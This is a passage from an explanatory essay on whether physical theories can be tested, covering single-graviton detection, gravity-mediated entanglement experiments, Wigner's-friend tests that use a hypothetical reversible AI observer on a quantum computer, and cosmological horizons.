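A graviton might instead knock an electron out of an atom, as a photon does in the photoelectric effect. In *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, Rothman and Boughn (2006) calculated that an atom's cross-section for a graviton is roughly the square of the Planck length, about 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. That is 10²² times smaller than the neutrino cross-section that Bethe and Peierls thought made detection impossible.

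Rothman and Boughn assumed a perfectly efficient detector made of hydrogen, with the mass of Jupiter. In a much heavier one, gravity would crush the atoms. For a source they chose a hot neutron star, where colliding particles emit gravitons, and they put the detector as close as it could go before the star's gravity tore it apart. The rate follows from the formula used for the neutrino. With their figures for the star, about 10⁸ gravitons cross each square centimetre per second. The detector has 10⁵⁴ atoms, and at these high energies the cross-section falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷² square centimetres, so

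10⁸ × 10⁵⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁷² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second

or about one graviton in 150 years. Rothman and Boughn's own estimate is at most one in a hundred years. The figure of one in ten years that often appears in popular accounts matches a different process in their article, in which the star's magnetic field turns light into gravitons. They go on to show that this process would not work near a neutron star.

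Neutrinos would swamp the signal. Rothman and Boughn estimate that a detector near a white dwarf, another possible source of gravitons, would register at least 10³³ neutrino events for every graviton event. A shield that could stop the neutrinos would have to be light years thick, and it would collapse into a black hole.

### Possible or designable?

Rothman and Boughn found no basic principle that forbids detecting a graviton, but they predicted that nobody will ever detect one. Boughn's *Nonquantum Gravity* (2008) repeats both claims and adds the conjecture that gravitons do not exist. On the scale used so far, this test looks physically possible but not designable.

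But the border between those two grades is unclear here, because the test would need a shield that the laws of gravity do not allow. The obstacle also depends on which sources happen to exist, since a test using a star that emitted many gravitons and no neutrinos would not need the shield. Rothman and Boughn recognised the difficulty and set some rules in advance. They assumed standard physics in four dimensions and required the experiment to fit into roughly the age of the universe. Even so, they conceded that someone might fill the solar system and beyond with tiny detectors.

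Their prediction also has a gap that Comte's had. It rests on the failure of every design they considered, so it covers only those designs. Dyson's proof is about mirrors, and Rothman and Boughn's main calculation is about electrons in atoms. Neither covers the case in which a solid object as a whole absorbs a graviton.

### A bar that absorbs one graviton

Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing*, propose a detector of this kind, a bar like Weber's but cold enough to show single steps of energy. Pikovski, a member of the team, gives the approximate cross-section of an object of mass M and length L:

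σ ≈ 2πf × GML²/c³

For an electron in an atom, this is about the square of the Planck length. For a 15-kilogram bar that vibrates at 100 hertz, it is about 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is about 10⁴² times larger. A wave of the strength LIGO typically detects sends about 10²⁴ gravitons per second through each square centimetre, so the bar should absorb roughly one per second while the wave stays at the bar's frequency.

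The experimenters would first cool the bar's slowest vibration to its lowest energy level. They would then monitor the energy continuously and wait for two neutron stars to merge. If the bar jumped up one level just as LIGO recorded a wave, they would conclude that it had absorbed a graviton. A heavier bar would not necessarily be better, because it might absorb several gravitons at once. If the bar absorbs N on average, the probability that it absorbs exactly one is

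P = N × e^(−N)

which is highest at N = 1, where it is 37%.

Tobar and colleagues calculate that a beryllium bar of about 15 kilograms would be best for a merger like one that LIGO detected in 2017. They would keep it at a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. Even at that temperature, there could be up to about a 30% chance that heat causes a false jump within 40 seconds. LIGO's timing would narrow the window, but a single match would still be weak evidence. The shape is also awkward, because a plain beryllium rod that vibrates at 100 hertz is 65 metres long by the formula they use.

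Compared with earlier bars, the bar would have to lose energy more slowly, be colder, or both, for a combined improvement of at least a factor of 100. Reading out its energy is harder, because the solid vibrating objects in which experimenters have resolved single energy levels weigh only micrograms. Tobar and colleagues specify the mass, the temperature and the tolerable noise, but they list several possible readout methods without choosing one. Their proposal is therefore a mostly complete design, and it does not require a planet-sized detector.

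### What would a click prove?

Carney and colleagues agree that detectors can be sensitive to single gravitons. They point out that an existing instrument at CERN, built to look for particles from the Sun, could in principle register gravitons at X-ray frequencies, though nobody knows of a strong enough source. But they argue that such a detection would not show that gravity is quantized.

In the photoelectric effect, light above a certain frequency knocks electrons out of a metal one at a time. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light consists of separate quanta. Physicists later found that a classical light wave would also knock out electrons one at a time, and at the same rate, as long as the electrons in the metal obey quantum mechanics. The discrete events can therefore come from the detector. Similarly, a classical gravitational wave could make a quantum bar jump between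 energy levels.

A classical light wave divides at a half-silvered mirror and can trigger detectors on both sides, while a single photon triggers only one. *The elusive signatures of quantum gravity* (Aspelmeyer and Carney, 2026) describes how Clauser, Aspect and others used this difference in beam-splitter experiments in the 1970s and 1980s to rule out a classical description of light.

The same kind of test would be extremely difficult for gravity. Suppose that nature provided a perfectly regular stream of gravitons, with the same number in every second. If a detector absorbs each graviton with probability η, the counts vary from second to second, and

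variance / mean = 1 − η

A classical wave gives a ratio of at least 1. Aspelmeyer and Carney write that a detector like LIGO absorbs only about one graviton in 10³⁰, so the ratio would differ from 1 by one part in 10³⁰. Detecting that difference would take around 10⁶⁰ measurements. Carney and colleagues conclude that such a test is probably impossible in practice.

Tobar and colleagues accept that their experiment could not prove that gravity is quantized. Pikovski replies that in the classical model the bar gains a quantum of energy while the wave loses nothing, so energy is not conserved in the individual event. If energy is conserved in each event, the wave must have lost exactly one quantum. Bohr was willing to give up strict conservation to explain beta decay, but Pauli kept it and was right, and most physicists would probably make Pauli's choice again. A detection would therefore be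 good evidence for gravitons, but only for people who already accept strict conservation of energy.

### Can gravity entangle two masses?

Another approach does not require detecting a graviton. It goes back to the 1957 Chapel Hill conference, where Feynman asked what happens to the gravitational field of an object in a superposition, a quantum state in which the object has no single definite position. If gravity is quantum, the field should be in a superposition too.

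Some experiments have already combined gravity with quantum matter. In 1975 Roberto Colella, Albert Overhauser and Samuel Werner put neutrons into superpositions of two heights and observed the effect of the Earth's gravity on them. The neutrons were quantum objects, but a classical gravitational field explains the result. *Quantum Gravity in a Laboratory?* (Huggett, Linnemann and Schneider, 2023) discusses a 1981 experiment in which Don Page and C. D. Geilker used radioactive decay to determine where to place heavy masses. If gravity came from the average over all possible outcomes and no outcome was ever singled out, a sensitive balance should have responded to that average, but it responded to the masses' actual positions. This counts against one classical theory of gravity but not against all of them.

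In 2017, *A Spin Entanglement Witness for Quantum Gravity*, by Bose and colleagues, and a separate paper by Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral proposed a more general test. Two masses, each in a superposition of two positions, interact only through gravity, and the experimenters check whether the masses become entangled. According to quantum information theory, two people who can only act on their own particles and exchange ordinary messages cannot entangle those particles. So if gravity acts locally and can carry only classical information, it cannot entangle the masses, and entanglement would show that gravity is not classical in this sense.

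In Bose and colleagues' version, each mass carries a spin, which acts like a tiny magnet. A magnetic field pushes the mass left or right depending on the spin, and because the spin is in a superposition, the mass goes both ways. The two masses then stay side by side for a few seconds. Finally, magnets bring each mass's two paths back together, and the experimenters measure the spins to look for entanglement. According to *Spatial Qubit Entanglement Witness for Quantum Natured Gravity* (2022), the two main difficulties are making the paths overlap exactly at the end and keeping the spins in superposition throughout.

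During the wait, gravity shifts the phase of the quantum state, its position in the cycle of a wave, by

φ = Gm²t/(ħd)

where m is each mass, d the distance between them and t the time. For masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, 200 micrometres apart for 2.5 seconds,

φ = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10⁻²⁸ × 2.5) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.8

This is the phase when the masses are closest, with the left one on its right-hand path and the right one on its left-hand path. The other combinations of paths have smaller phases, and the entanglement depends on the differences:

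Δφ = φ(closest) + φ(farthest) − 2 × φ(middle)

If each mass's two paths are 100 micrometres apart, the three distances are 200, 400 and 300 micrometres. The phases are then 0.79, 0.40 and 0.53, and Δφ is about 0.13. The strongest entanglement needs a Δφ of π (about 3.14), so the signal would be weak. Paths much farther apart would bring Δφ close to the full 0.8.

If such an experiment succeeded, Dyson's hypothesis about single gravitons could still be true, but his conclusion that quantum gravity would be untestable would be false. Physicists can test a theory through indirect evidence, just as they can estimate the temperature inside the Sun without a thermometer. However, Aspelmeyer and Carney point out that entanglement would not show which quantum theory is right, because it would fit both gravitons and theories in which gravity arises from the collective behaviour of something more basic.

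### How far away is the experiment?

The heaviest object yet put into a superposition is a sapphire resonator in which about 10¹⁷ atoms, weighing 16 micrograms, vibrated in two opposite directions at once. It is more than a million times heavier than the masses in the calculation above. But its two states were only a few attometres (10⁻¹⁸ metres) apart, and the gravity experiment needs a separation of about 100 micrometres, more than ten trillion times larger. Two such resonators a millimetre apart would take more than ten billion years to build up a phase difference of 1.

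Experimenters also want to measure the gravity of very small objects. In their June 2026 review, Aspelmeyer and Carney give the smallest so far as a 90-milligram gold sphere, about nine billion times too heavy for Bose and colleagues' scheme. In November, *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet* (Starr, 2026) reported that a newer experiment had beaten that record.

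A superposition breaks down when stray gas molecules or heat radiation reveal where the object is. For masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms and a wait of two seconds, the pressure would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ pascals, a hundred billion billion times lower than atmospheric pressure. Heavier masses may make this easier. The gravitational phase grows as m², but the damage from gas molecules grows only as m^(2/3), so experimenters could shorten the wait and tolerate more gas. Aspelmeyer and Carney estimate that two lead spheres of 50 micrometres would become detectably entangled in a hundredth of a second, even with paths only 100 nanometres apart.

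Aspelmeyer and Carney consider the remaining obstacles more technical than fundamental, and think a test may be plausible within two decades. Physicists are closer to being able to design this test than the planet-sized graviton detector, because they can specify the masses, times and pressures. But nobody has shown how to make the superposition.

### Could classical gravity do the same?

In *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement* (October 2025), the British physicists Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl challenged the reasoning behind the experiment. They accept that a classical field cannot carry quantum information, but argue that matter can. Quantum field theory describes matter as excitations of fields. In its calculations, two objects can exchange virtual particles, which are brief disturbances that no detector registers. On their account, a classical gravitational field could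 trigger such an exchange of virtual matter between the masses and so entangle them.

Many physicists replied that Aziz and Howl's calculation was wrong. Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025), in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*, say that it drops a term at one step and uses it at another, and they find that a consistent calculation gives no effect unless the two objects' quantum waves overlap. Diósi (2025), in *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields*, solved the equations exactly, where Aziz and Howl had used an approximation, and found no entanglement. *Can classical theories of gravity produce entanglement?* (2026) traces the result to particles drifting from one object to the other, which would create the same entanglement without gravity.

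Marletto and colleagues also argue that the effect would not matter even if it existed. Physicists often entangle particles by switching on a laser, but nobody says that the person at the switch, who is a classical system, carried the entanglement. Likewise, gravity would only have triggered an exchange that quantum matter carried out.

Di Biagio (2025), in *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality*, agrees that matter would carry the entanglement but draws a different conclusion. An experimenter sees only that two masses have become entangled, not what carried the entanglement. The theorems assume that gravity carried it, so the result is evidence against classical gravity only given that assumption. Di Biagio's other example, which does not depend on Aziz and Howl's calculation, is a model due to Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose. It gives the gravitational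 field a definite value everywhere, yet predicts that masses can become entangled.

The critics have the better case on the calculation, since several groups found the error or its consequences by different methods. Aziz and Howl still kept the claim in a version revised in July 2026. Di Biagio's point holds whichever side is right about the calculation, and Duhem's argument applies here as it did to the Bell tests. But experimenters can test the assumptions separately. Aziz and Howl say that their effect depends on the experimental settings differently from the quantum one, so varying the settings could distinguish the two.

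Oppenheim's *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime* (November 2026) works out when a classical theory could imitate the signal. The result covers all theories that join classical gravity to quantum matter, provided that systems change continuously and without memory of the past. In these theories, two masses on opposite sides of a plane cannot become entangled unless the theory spreads each object's mass over a distance about as large as the gap between them. That would weaken the ordinary gravitational force between them about tenfold, so measuring the force at that distance, even with an error of tens of percent, could rule out the imitation.

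In theories of this kind, masses must also jitter at random by at least a minimum amount. Oppenheim uses existing measurements of gravity at short distances to estimate that this minimum is about five orders of magnitude below what LISA Pathfinder, a European space mission that tracked two freely falling metal cubes, could detect. Finding less jitter than this with a more sensitive instrument would count against the whole class of theories, without anyone having to put a heavy object into a superposition.

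## Wigner's friend: a test that needs a thinking observer inside a quantum computer

Quantum mechanics describes an isolated system as changing smoothly and predictably, but when somebody measures the system, physicists apply a different rule that gives a random result. They disagree about what counts as a measurement and whether measurements follow a separate law. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner described a thought experiment in which one physicist makes a measurement and another treats the first as a quantum system. Others have since worked out how a laboratory could perform it, using a human-level artificial intelligence running on an enormous quantum computer. In November 2026 two physicists reported a miniature version that needed at most eight quantum bits.

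### The measurement problem

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition of them, such as

(|0⟩ + |1⟩) / √2

Someone who measures this qubit finds 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and from then on treats the qubit as being in that state. Physicists call this change collapse. But the measuring device and the person are made of atoms, and if the smooth rule applies to them too, nothing collapses. The measurement problem, which Walleghem (2026) raises in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, is the question of which observers should apply the collapse rule, given that a measured system always belongs to some larger closed system that should evolve smoothly.

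In Wigner's thought experiment, a friend measures the qubit in a sealed laboratory and sees either 0 or 1. Wigner, outside, applies the smooth rule to the whole laboratory and obtains

(|0⟩ |friend saw 0⟩ + |1⟩ |friend saw 1⟩) / √2

Wigner found this absurd, because it implied that his friend was in "suspended animation" until she answered his question. He concluded that the smooth rule must fail for conscious beings.

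Collapse theories change the equations so that superpositions of large objects, or of observers, really end. No-collapse theories apply the smooth rule to everything. In Hugh Everett's 1957 theory, often called many worlds, both results occur and different versions of the friend see them. In Bohm's theory the wave also keeps both parts, but the particles have definite positions, so there is one friend who sees one result.

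### Deutsch's reversible observer

In 1985 the British physicist David Deutsch proposed an experiment to test whether observation causes collapse. The friend would be a machine that thinks as well as a human being and whose designers can run it backwards. The experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenters prepare the qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, called "plus".
2. The machine measures whether the qubit is 0 or 1 and thinks about the result. It writes a note saying that it knows the value, without saying which value it is.
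3. The experimenters reverse everything that happened in the machine and the qubit, but keep the note.
4. They check whether the qubit is in the plus state or in the "minus" state, (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

If nothing collapsed, the reversal restores the plus state and the last step always gives plus. If the machine's observation caused a collapse, the qubit comes back as |0⟩ or |1⟩, and plus and minus are equally likely. Twenty plus results in a row would then have a probability of 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. A reproducible minus result would count against the no-collapse theories, once the experimenters had ruled out faults in the equipment.

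Deutsch thought that a run of plus results would establish Everett's theory. He argued that the machine would remember having known a single value, although the interference at the end required both values, so it would have to infer that several copies of itself had existed. But Bohm's theory also predicts plus every time, and in that theory there is only one machine.

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, point out another difficulty with the note: the reversal works only if the note is identical in both cases, down to its atoms. A machine that was really thinking about 0 might add a comma that it would leave out when thinking about 1, and the comma would spoil the experiment. The machine must therefore commit to a fixed message beforehand, so the message is no evidence of what it thought. This objection removes Deutsch's proof that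 the machine had a definite experience, but it does not affect the test of collapse, which depends only on the plus and minus results.

### Collapse theories that need no observer

Physicists can already test some collapse theories without a thinking machine. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that the wave of every particle shrinks at random to a width of about 10⁻⁷ metres, on average once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A single particle almost never does this. But in a solid object one collapse fixes the position of the whole, and an object with 10²³ particles undergoes

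10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 10⁷ collapses per second

so the pointer of a measuring instrument cannot stay in two places for long.

Each collapse also gives the particle a slight jolt, so matter should warm up a little and its charged particles should give off faint X-rays. Experimenters look for these X-rays with detectors deep underground. In 2020 a team using a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy ruled out the simplest version of Diósi and Penrose's model, in which gravity causes the collapse. In 2025 the team running XENONnT, a dark matter detector in the same laboratory, tested the successor to the 1986 theory and ruled out its original values for the strength and width of the collapse.

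Supporters can reply that the collapses are weaker, or follow a more complicated pattern that produces less radiation. But they cannot weaken the collapses indefinitely, because if the effect is too weak, pointers no longer settle in one place and the theory fails to do what it was designed to do. Grand unified theories set no such limit on how long a proton may live.

A thinking quantum computer might be a poor test of this kind of collapse. Large quantum computers will need error correction, which spreads information over many components so that the machine can repair a fault in a few of them. Wiseman and colleagues note that the collapses proposed in 1986 are rare, random and local, so error correction would repair them along with other faults. Deutsch's machine could then give plus every time even if the theory were true. Putting heavy objects in two places at once would test the theory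 better. Deutsch's experiment is the right test of Wigner's own idea that the mind causes collapse.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues combined Wigner's friend with the kind of experiment Bell proposed. Their theorem tests assumptions about what observers see, whatever theory is correct.

The simplest version has three people. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Charlie, in a sealed laboratory, and the other to Bob, far away. Charlie always makes the same measurement and gets a result c, which is +1 or −1. Alice, outside the laboratory, has two settings. At setting 0 she asks Charlie what he saw and records his answer as her own result. At setting 1 she reverses Charlie's measurement, as in Deutsch's experiment, and then measures the particle differently. Bob chooses between two ordinary measurements.

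The theorem needs two assumptions about the world:

- Absoluteness of observed events: whatever somebody observes is a single fact for everyone. It is not a fact only for one observer or in one of many worlds.
- Local agency: a properly randomised choice is not correlated with relevant events that a signal from it, travelling at the speed of light, could not reach.

Together these limit S, the combination of averages that physicists use in Bell tests. Consider only the runs in which Charlie gets a particular c. Let b₀ and b₁ be Bob's average results at his two settings, and a₁ Alice's average when she reverses the measurement. By local agency, none of these depends on what the other person chooses. When Alice asks Charlie, her result is c, so those runs contribute c(b₀ + b₁) to S. For the other runs, two limits hold for any pair of results that are always +1 or −1:

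average of (Alice's result × Bob's) at Bob's setting 0 ≤ 1 − |a₁ − b₀|

average of (Alice's result × Bob's) at Bob's setting 1 ≥ |a₁ + b₁| − 1

S adds the average for Bob's setting 0 and subtracts the one for his setting 1. Therefore

S ≤ c(b₀ + b₁) + 2 − |a₁ − b₀| − |a₁ + b₁|

S ≤ c(b₀ + b₁) + 2 − |b₀ + b₁| ≤ 2

This holds for both values of c, so it holds on average. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2√2, because Alice is in effect choosing between two measurements of an entangled particle. Asking Charlie is equivalent to measuring the particle as he did, and the reversal restores the entanglement.

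The limit is the same as Bell's, but the proof assumes less because it does not require hidden variables to explain the correlations. A physicist can avoid Bell's conclusion by saying that the results are correlated but random, with nothing fixing them beforehand. That response does not work here, because the proof above already allows for it. When Alice and Bob have three settings each, the two limits differ, and some correlations exceed Bell's limit but not the Local Friendliness limit. Del Santo and Gisin describe a version with a second friend on Bob's side, in which the assumptions limit a similar sum to 6 and quantum mechanics allows about 7.345.

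Bell tests depend on absoluteness too, though physicists rarely say so. In 2005 Adrian Kent pointed out that nobody knows for certain where and when a measurement result comes into existence. If results came into existence only when someone brought the records from both sides together, even the best Bell tests would have had no separate results to compare. Experimenters assume that a result is real once a detector has made a lasting record of it.

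Bong and colleagues also did an experiment in which the measured system was a photon's polarization and the friend was the photon's path. The results exceeded the limit. One can still keep the assumptions by denying that a photon's path can observe anything, as most physicists and philosophers probably would.

### An artificial intelligence as the friend

Wiseman and colleagues wanted a friend whose observations would be harder to dismiss. A human being will not do, because nobody can reverse what happens in a brain. They chose a human-level AI and replaced the assumption of absoluteness with three others:

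- *Physical supervenience.* Any thought depends on physical events in a brain or computer, at a definite place and time.
- *Ego absolutism.* My communicable thoughts are absolutely real. (Readers should apply this to their own thoughts.)
- *Friendliness.* If a system displays mental abilities at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine.

They refer to thoughts because they consider these easier to identify and less controversial than consciousness. The theorem also needs two assumptions about technology: that a digital computer can run a human-level AI, and that very large and fast quantum computers are possible. Together with local agency, this makes six assumptions, and they cannot all be true.

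The AI, called Quall-E, would first talk to people until they accepted it as their equal. During this stage the quantum computer would work like an ordinary one. Quall-E would then receive a qubit, observe it, think about the result and send Alice a message, which would take a human about a second. Alice would either read the message or return it unread and have the computer run backwards for another second. Meanwhile, no other information could leave the machine.

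Bob would have to be about a light-second (300,000 kilometres) away, somewhat less than the distance to the Moon. Otherwise a signal could pass between his side and Alice's while Quall-E was thinking. Bob and Alice must also be thinking beings, because the new assumptions make thoughts real but don't cover clicks in a detector. An AI on an ordinary computer could take Bob's place.

The experiment also raises ethical questions. Quall-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy the version of itself that made the observation. Wiseman and colleagues would need its consent and an ethics committee's approval, and perhaps would also need to give it a way to stop any run. They would prefer to repeat the experiment with several AIs, in case one of them only pretended to look at the qubit.

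If the results broke the limit, supporters of each theory would have to deny a different assumption:

| Theory | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|
| Hidden variables, such as Bohm's theory | Local agency |
| A version of many worlds with a single non-physical mind | Physical supervenience |
| Everett's many worlds, and other theories in which facts are relative | Ego absolutism |
| The collapse theory of 1986 | Friendliness |
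| Penrose's theory of mind and collapse | A digital computer can run a human-level AI |
| Thinking causes collapse | Large, fast quantum computers are possible |

A successful experiment would refute the last two theories, since they imply that nobody can carry it out. The first four would survive because, as with the Bell tests, the results would not show which assumption is false. But the popular position that quantum mechanics needs no interpretation would become untenable, because the physicists who hold it deny none of the six assumptions and would have to reject one.

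### The size of the computer

Wiseman and colleagues estimate the size of the machine in steps. They assume that a human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second. Each takes about 10⁴ elementary logical steps, so one second of thought takes 10¹⁹. A computer that can run backwards must not erase anything, and the simplest way to ensure this is to keep an extra bit for every step. Moving data around the machine triples the number, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ logical qubits. (A logical qubit is one that error correction protects, and it consists of many physical qubits.)

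Many steps can happen at the same time. If the program runs 10⁷ processes in parallel and each operation is itself partly parallel, one second of thought takes 10¹¹ successive steps. Moving data between distant parts of the machine raises this to about 10¹⁴. With error correction, each step takes about 189 microseconds, so the total time is

10¹⁴ × 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 600 years

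At that speed Bob would have to be hundreds of light years away.

The authors call these figures rough upper bounds. They hope that faster components and better error correction could make the machine 10⁴ to 10⁶ times faster, and that knowing the program's structure could speed it up by a further factor of 10³ to 10⁴, or more. At the upper end, this would bring Quall-E to human speed. The AI might also need less computing. They calculate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would need only about 10¹² operations a second to write at human speed. By their formulas, a second of thought would then take about five months and 3 × 10¹⁶ logical qubits.

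They say less about reducing the number of qubits, which looks at least as hard. By their rule of thumb of 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, the machine needs 3 × 10²² physical qubits. A superconducting qubit now takes up roughly a square millimetre, so the chips would cover the Earth's surface about sixty times. Programmers can use fewer qubits by reversing parts of the calculation as they go, but this takes more steps, and the machine is already too slow. In November 2025, Quantinuum introduced a computer that makes 48 error-corrected logical qubits out of 98 physical ones. A machine with a million times as many logical qubits would still have too few by a factor of more than 10¹¹.

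Wiseman and colleagues aimed for an experiment that would be plausible within decades rather than centuries if current trends continued. Del Santo and Gisin wrote in October 2026 that it remains "in the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. Their judgement fits the hardware better, because a timescale of decades requires several large improvements and computers that grow by a factor no technology has yet achieved in that time. Engineers can still use the estimate to see which quantities matter most, as they could with Weiss's estimate for gravitational waves. The test is physically possible if quantum mechanics holds for such large machines, but its design is only partly complete because nobody has written the AI program in a reversible form.

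### Simple agents on a real processor

Experimenters can meanwhile use friends more complicated than a photon's path. In 2025 Will Zeng and colleagues published tests, run on quantum computers, in which they enlarged the friend step by step. They measured its size by the "branch factor", which compares how hard it is to tell the friend's two possible records apart with how hard it is to make them interfere.

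Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, instead gave the friend something to do. They built four simple agents as reversible circuits and ran them on an IBM processor:

- The reflex agent records the value of its qubit and sets a switch to match.
- The guessing agent records the value and predicts what a second measurement will show after a known rotation of the qubit. An ideal agent would be right 75% of the time, and on the processor it was right 71.5% of the time.
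- The betting agent bets that the second measurement will show 1. It stakes a quarter of a unit if it first saw 0 and three quarters if it first saw 1, because those are the probabilities of winning.
- The fourth agent plays the same game but always stakes three quarters.

Laux and Cavalcanti calculated the best policies beforehand and built them into the circuits, so none of the agents works anything out. The largest circuit, for the betting agent, uses eight qubits, including one for Bob and two that choose the settings at random.

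They subtract 2 from S (and change some signs), so that Local Friendliness requires a value of at most 0 and the quantum maximum is 0.828. Each result on the processor is the average of ten runs of 10,000 trials:

| Agent | Two-qubit operations when Alice reverses | Simulation with noise | IBM processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 5 | 0.679 | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing | 7 | 0.666 | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
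| Fixed stake | 7 | 0.676 | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
| Betting | 9 | 0.663 | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

The results for all four agents exceeded the limit. Noise can also make Alice misread Charlie's record. If this happens with probability ε, the limit rises from 0 to 4ε. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated ε at no more than about 2.3%, which gives a limit of about 0.09, still well below the results.

The experiment leaves two loopholes open. All the qubits were on one chip, whereas Alice and Bob should have been about 1.8 kilometres apart for the longest circuit. The processor also generated the random settings itself, so they may not have been independent of everything else that happened on it. Laux and Cavalcanti suggest linking separate devices and supplying the settings from outside.

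The results also fall as the agents become more complicated, by much more than the simulation predicted. The likely explanation is ordinary faults that the simulation left out, such as unwanted interactions between neighbouring qubits. But the results would fall in the same way if complicated observers caused collapse, and Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge that their data cannot exclude this. The full experiment would have the same problem, because if Quall-E failed to break the limit, physicists would first suspect the computer. They could check by running a program of the same size that does not think. If quantum interference disappeared only for the thinking program, Wigner's idea would deserve serious attention.

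### What counts as an observer?

Every experiment of this kind tests Local Friendliness together with an auxiliary assumption about what counts as an observer. In Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, any physical system can observe another by interacting with it. Anyone who accepts this must conclude that the photon experiments have already refuted Local Friendliness, apart from the usual loopholes. Someone who instead requires an observer to store information and act on it could draw the same conclusion from the IBM results. Laux and Cavalcanti do not claim that their agents are equivalent to human observers. They write that AI has advanced remarkably since the 2022 proposal, while quantum computers "lag far behind".

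A defender of Local Friendliness can reject each new friend as too simple. The Friendliness assumption is meant to prevent this by fixing the standard in advance. Anyone who accepts the assumption and has talked to Quall-E as an equal cannot later say that Quall-E observed nothing.

But nobody can check whether Quall-E is thinking during the test. People judge its abilities while the computer is working normally. During the test the computer is in a superposition of very different states, and looking inside would destroy it. Friendliness therefore applies a judgement made during normal operation to a situation in which nobody can repeat that judgement. Supporters of the 1986 collapse theory have a principled reason to reject this step, because on their theory nothing in the superposed machine corresponds to one thought rather than the other. Del Santo and Gisin also call it debatable whether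 such an AI would be a genuine observer.

### Testable against which rival?

A theory may be testable against one rival but not against another. Deutsch (2016) argues in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* that a scientific theory is an explanation, and that a crucial test needs at least two good explanations of the same facts. Ideally, every possible result creates a problem for all but one of them. If there is no good rival, a failed prediction is a problem to investigate but does not refute the theory. In 2011, for example, neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Nobody had a good theory that explained this, and the cause turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

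Deutsch was replying to Kent, who argued in 2010 that Everett's theory is untestable. Kent reasoned that if every possible result happens, no result can contradict the theory, and the numbers that other physicists read as probabilities have no significance.

Deutsch first answers that even a theory on which everything possible happens can fail a test. Suppose a rival theory predicts one result and experimenters get that result every time. The first theory has made no false prediction, but Deutsch regards it as refuted because it leaves the regularity unexplained and the rival explains it. He then argues that Everett's theory has more content than "everything happens". On certain assumptions about rational choice, someone who believed the theory would bet on experiments exactly as if the usual probabilities applied. Heavy losses would count against the theory, so ordinary tests of quantum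 probabilities would test Everett's theory too.

The betting argument is controversial because critics doubt that its rules of rational choice make sense for someone who expects every outcome to happen. Deutsch also denies that experiments ever make a theory more probable, which few scientists would accept and which contradicts Dawid's approach. The reversal experiment depends on neither the betting argument nor Deutsch's view of probability. Everett's theory predicts that the experiment will give plus every time, so a reproducible minus would contradict the theory. The theory is therefore falsifiable by Popper's criterion, and the experiment can test it against any collapse theory that specifies clearly enough when collapse happens.

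No such experiment can distinguish Everett's theory from Bohm's, because the standard versions make the same predictions. Supporters of Everett's theory reply that the lack of a test is no reason to prefer either one, since neither can be tested against the other. Critics object that experiments test predictions, and that Everett's theory is one of countless stories that fit the same predictions. They argue that if such a story counted as testable because its predictions are, any fanciful addition to a successful theory would count too.

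The critics are right that the reversal experiment cannot decide between Everett's theory and Bohm's, but it can test the claim, made by both, that the wave never collapses. It cannot show whether the other results are as real as the one we see, as Everett's theory also claims. Deutsch would settle the matter by comparing explanations, and he considers Bohm's a bad one because it relies on random starting positions for the particles. This argument is about what makes a good explanation, and physicists who do not mind randomness have no reason to accept it.

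An observation might still distinguish Bohm's theory from Everett's if someone changed one of them. The physicist Antony Valentini has proposed that in the very early universe the particles in Bohm's theory did not yet follow the usual quantum probabilities. If so, the deviation may have left traces in the cosmic microwave background that Everett's theory would not predict.

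## Other universes: claims that no instrument could check directly

Some cosmologists think that the universe we see is a small part of a multiverse, a vast space in which the masses of particles and the strengths of forces vary from region to region. Unlike the many worlds of Everett's theory, these regions are ordinary places, but nearly all of them are so far away that the structure of spacetime prevents any signal from them from ever reaching us, however good our equipment. Searches for indirect traces of other universes have not confirmed any, although a prediction that Steven Weinberg based on the idea in 1987 was roughly right. Physicists still disagree about whether the multiverse is a scientific idea.

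### Horizons

*Expanding Confusion*, by Davis and Lineweaver, describes two distances that limit what we can observe. One is the particle horizon, the distance to the farthest matter whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. It is now about 46 billion light years, more than three times as far as light could have travelled in the age of the universe if space had not expanded.

The event horizon is the distance beyond which light that sets out today will never arrive. Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t relative to today. Measured on today's scale, the total distance that light can still cover is

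∫ c dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future

If the expansion were slowing down, this total could grow without limit, and we would eventually see everything. But the expansion is accelerating. At a steady rate H, a(t) = e^(Ht) and the total is c/H, which is about 17 billion light years for the rate our universe is approaching. Including matter in the calculation gives about 16 billion. Galaxies at that distance are crossing the event horizon now. We will keep receiving light they emitted in the past, but we will never see anything that happens there from now on.

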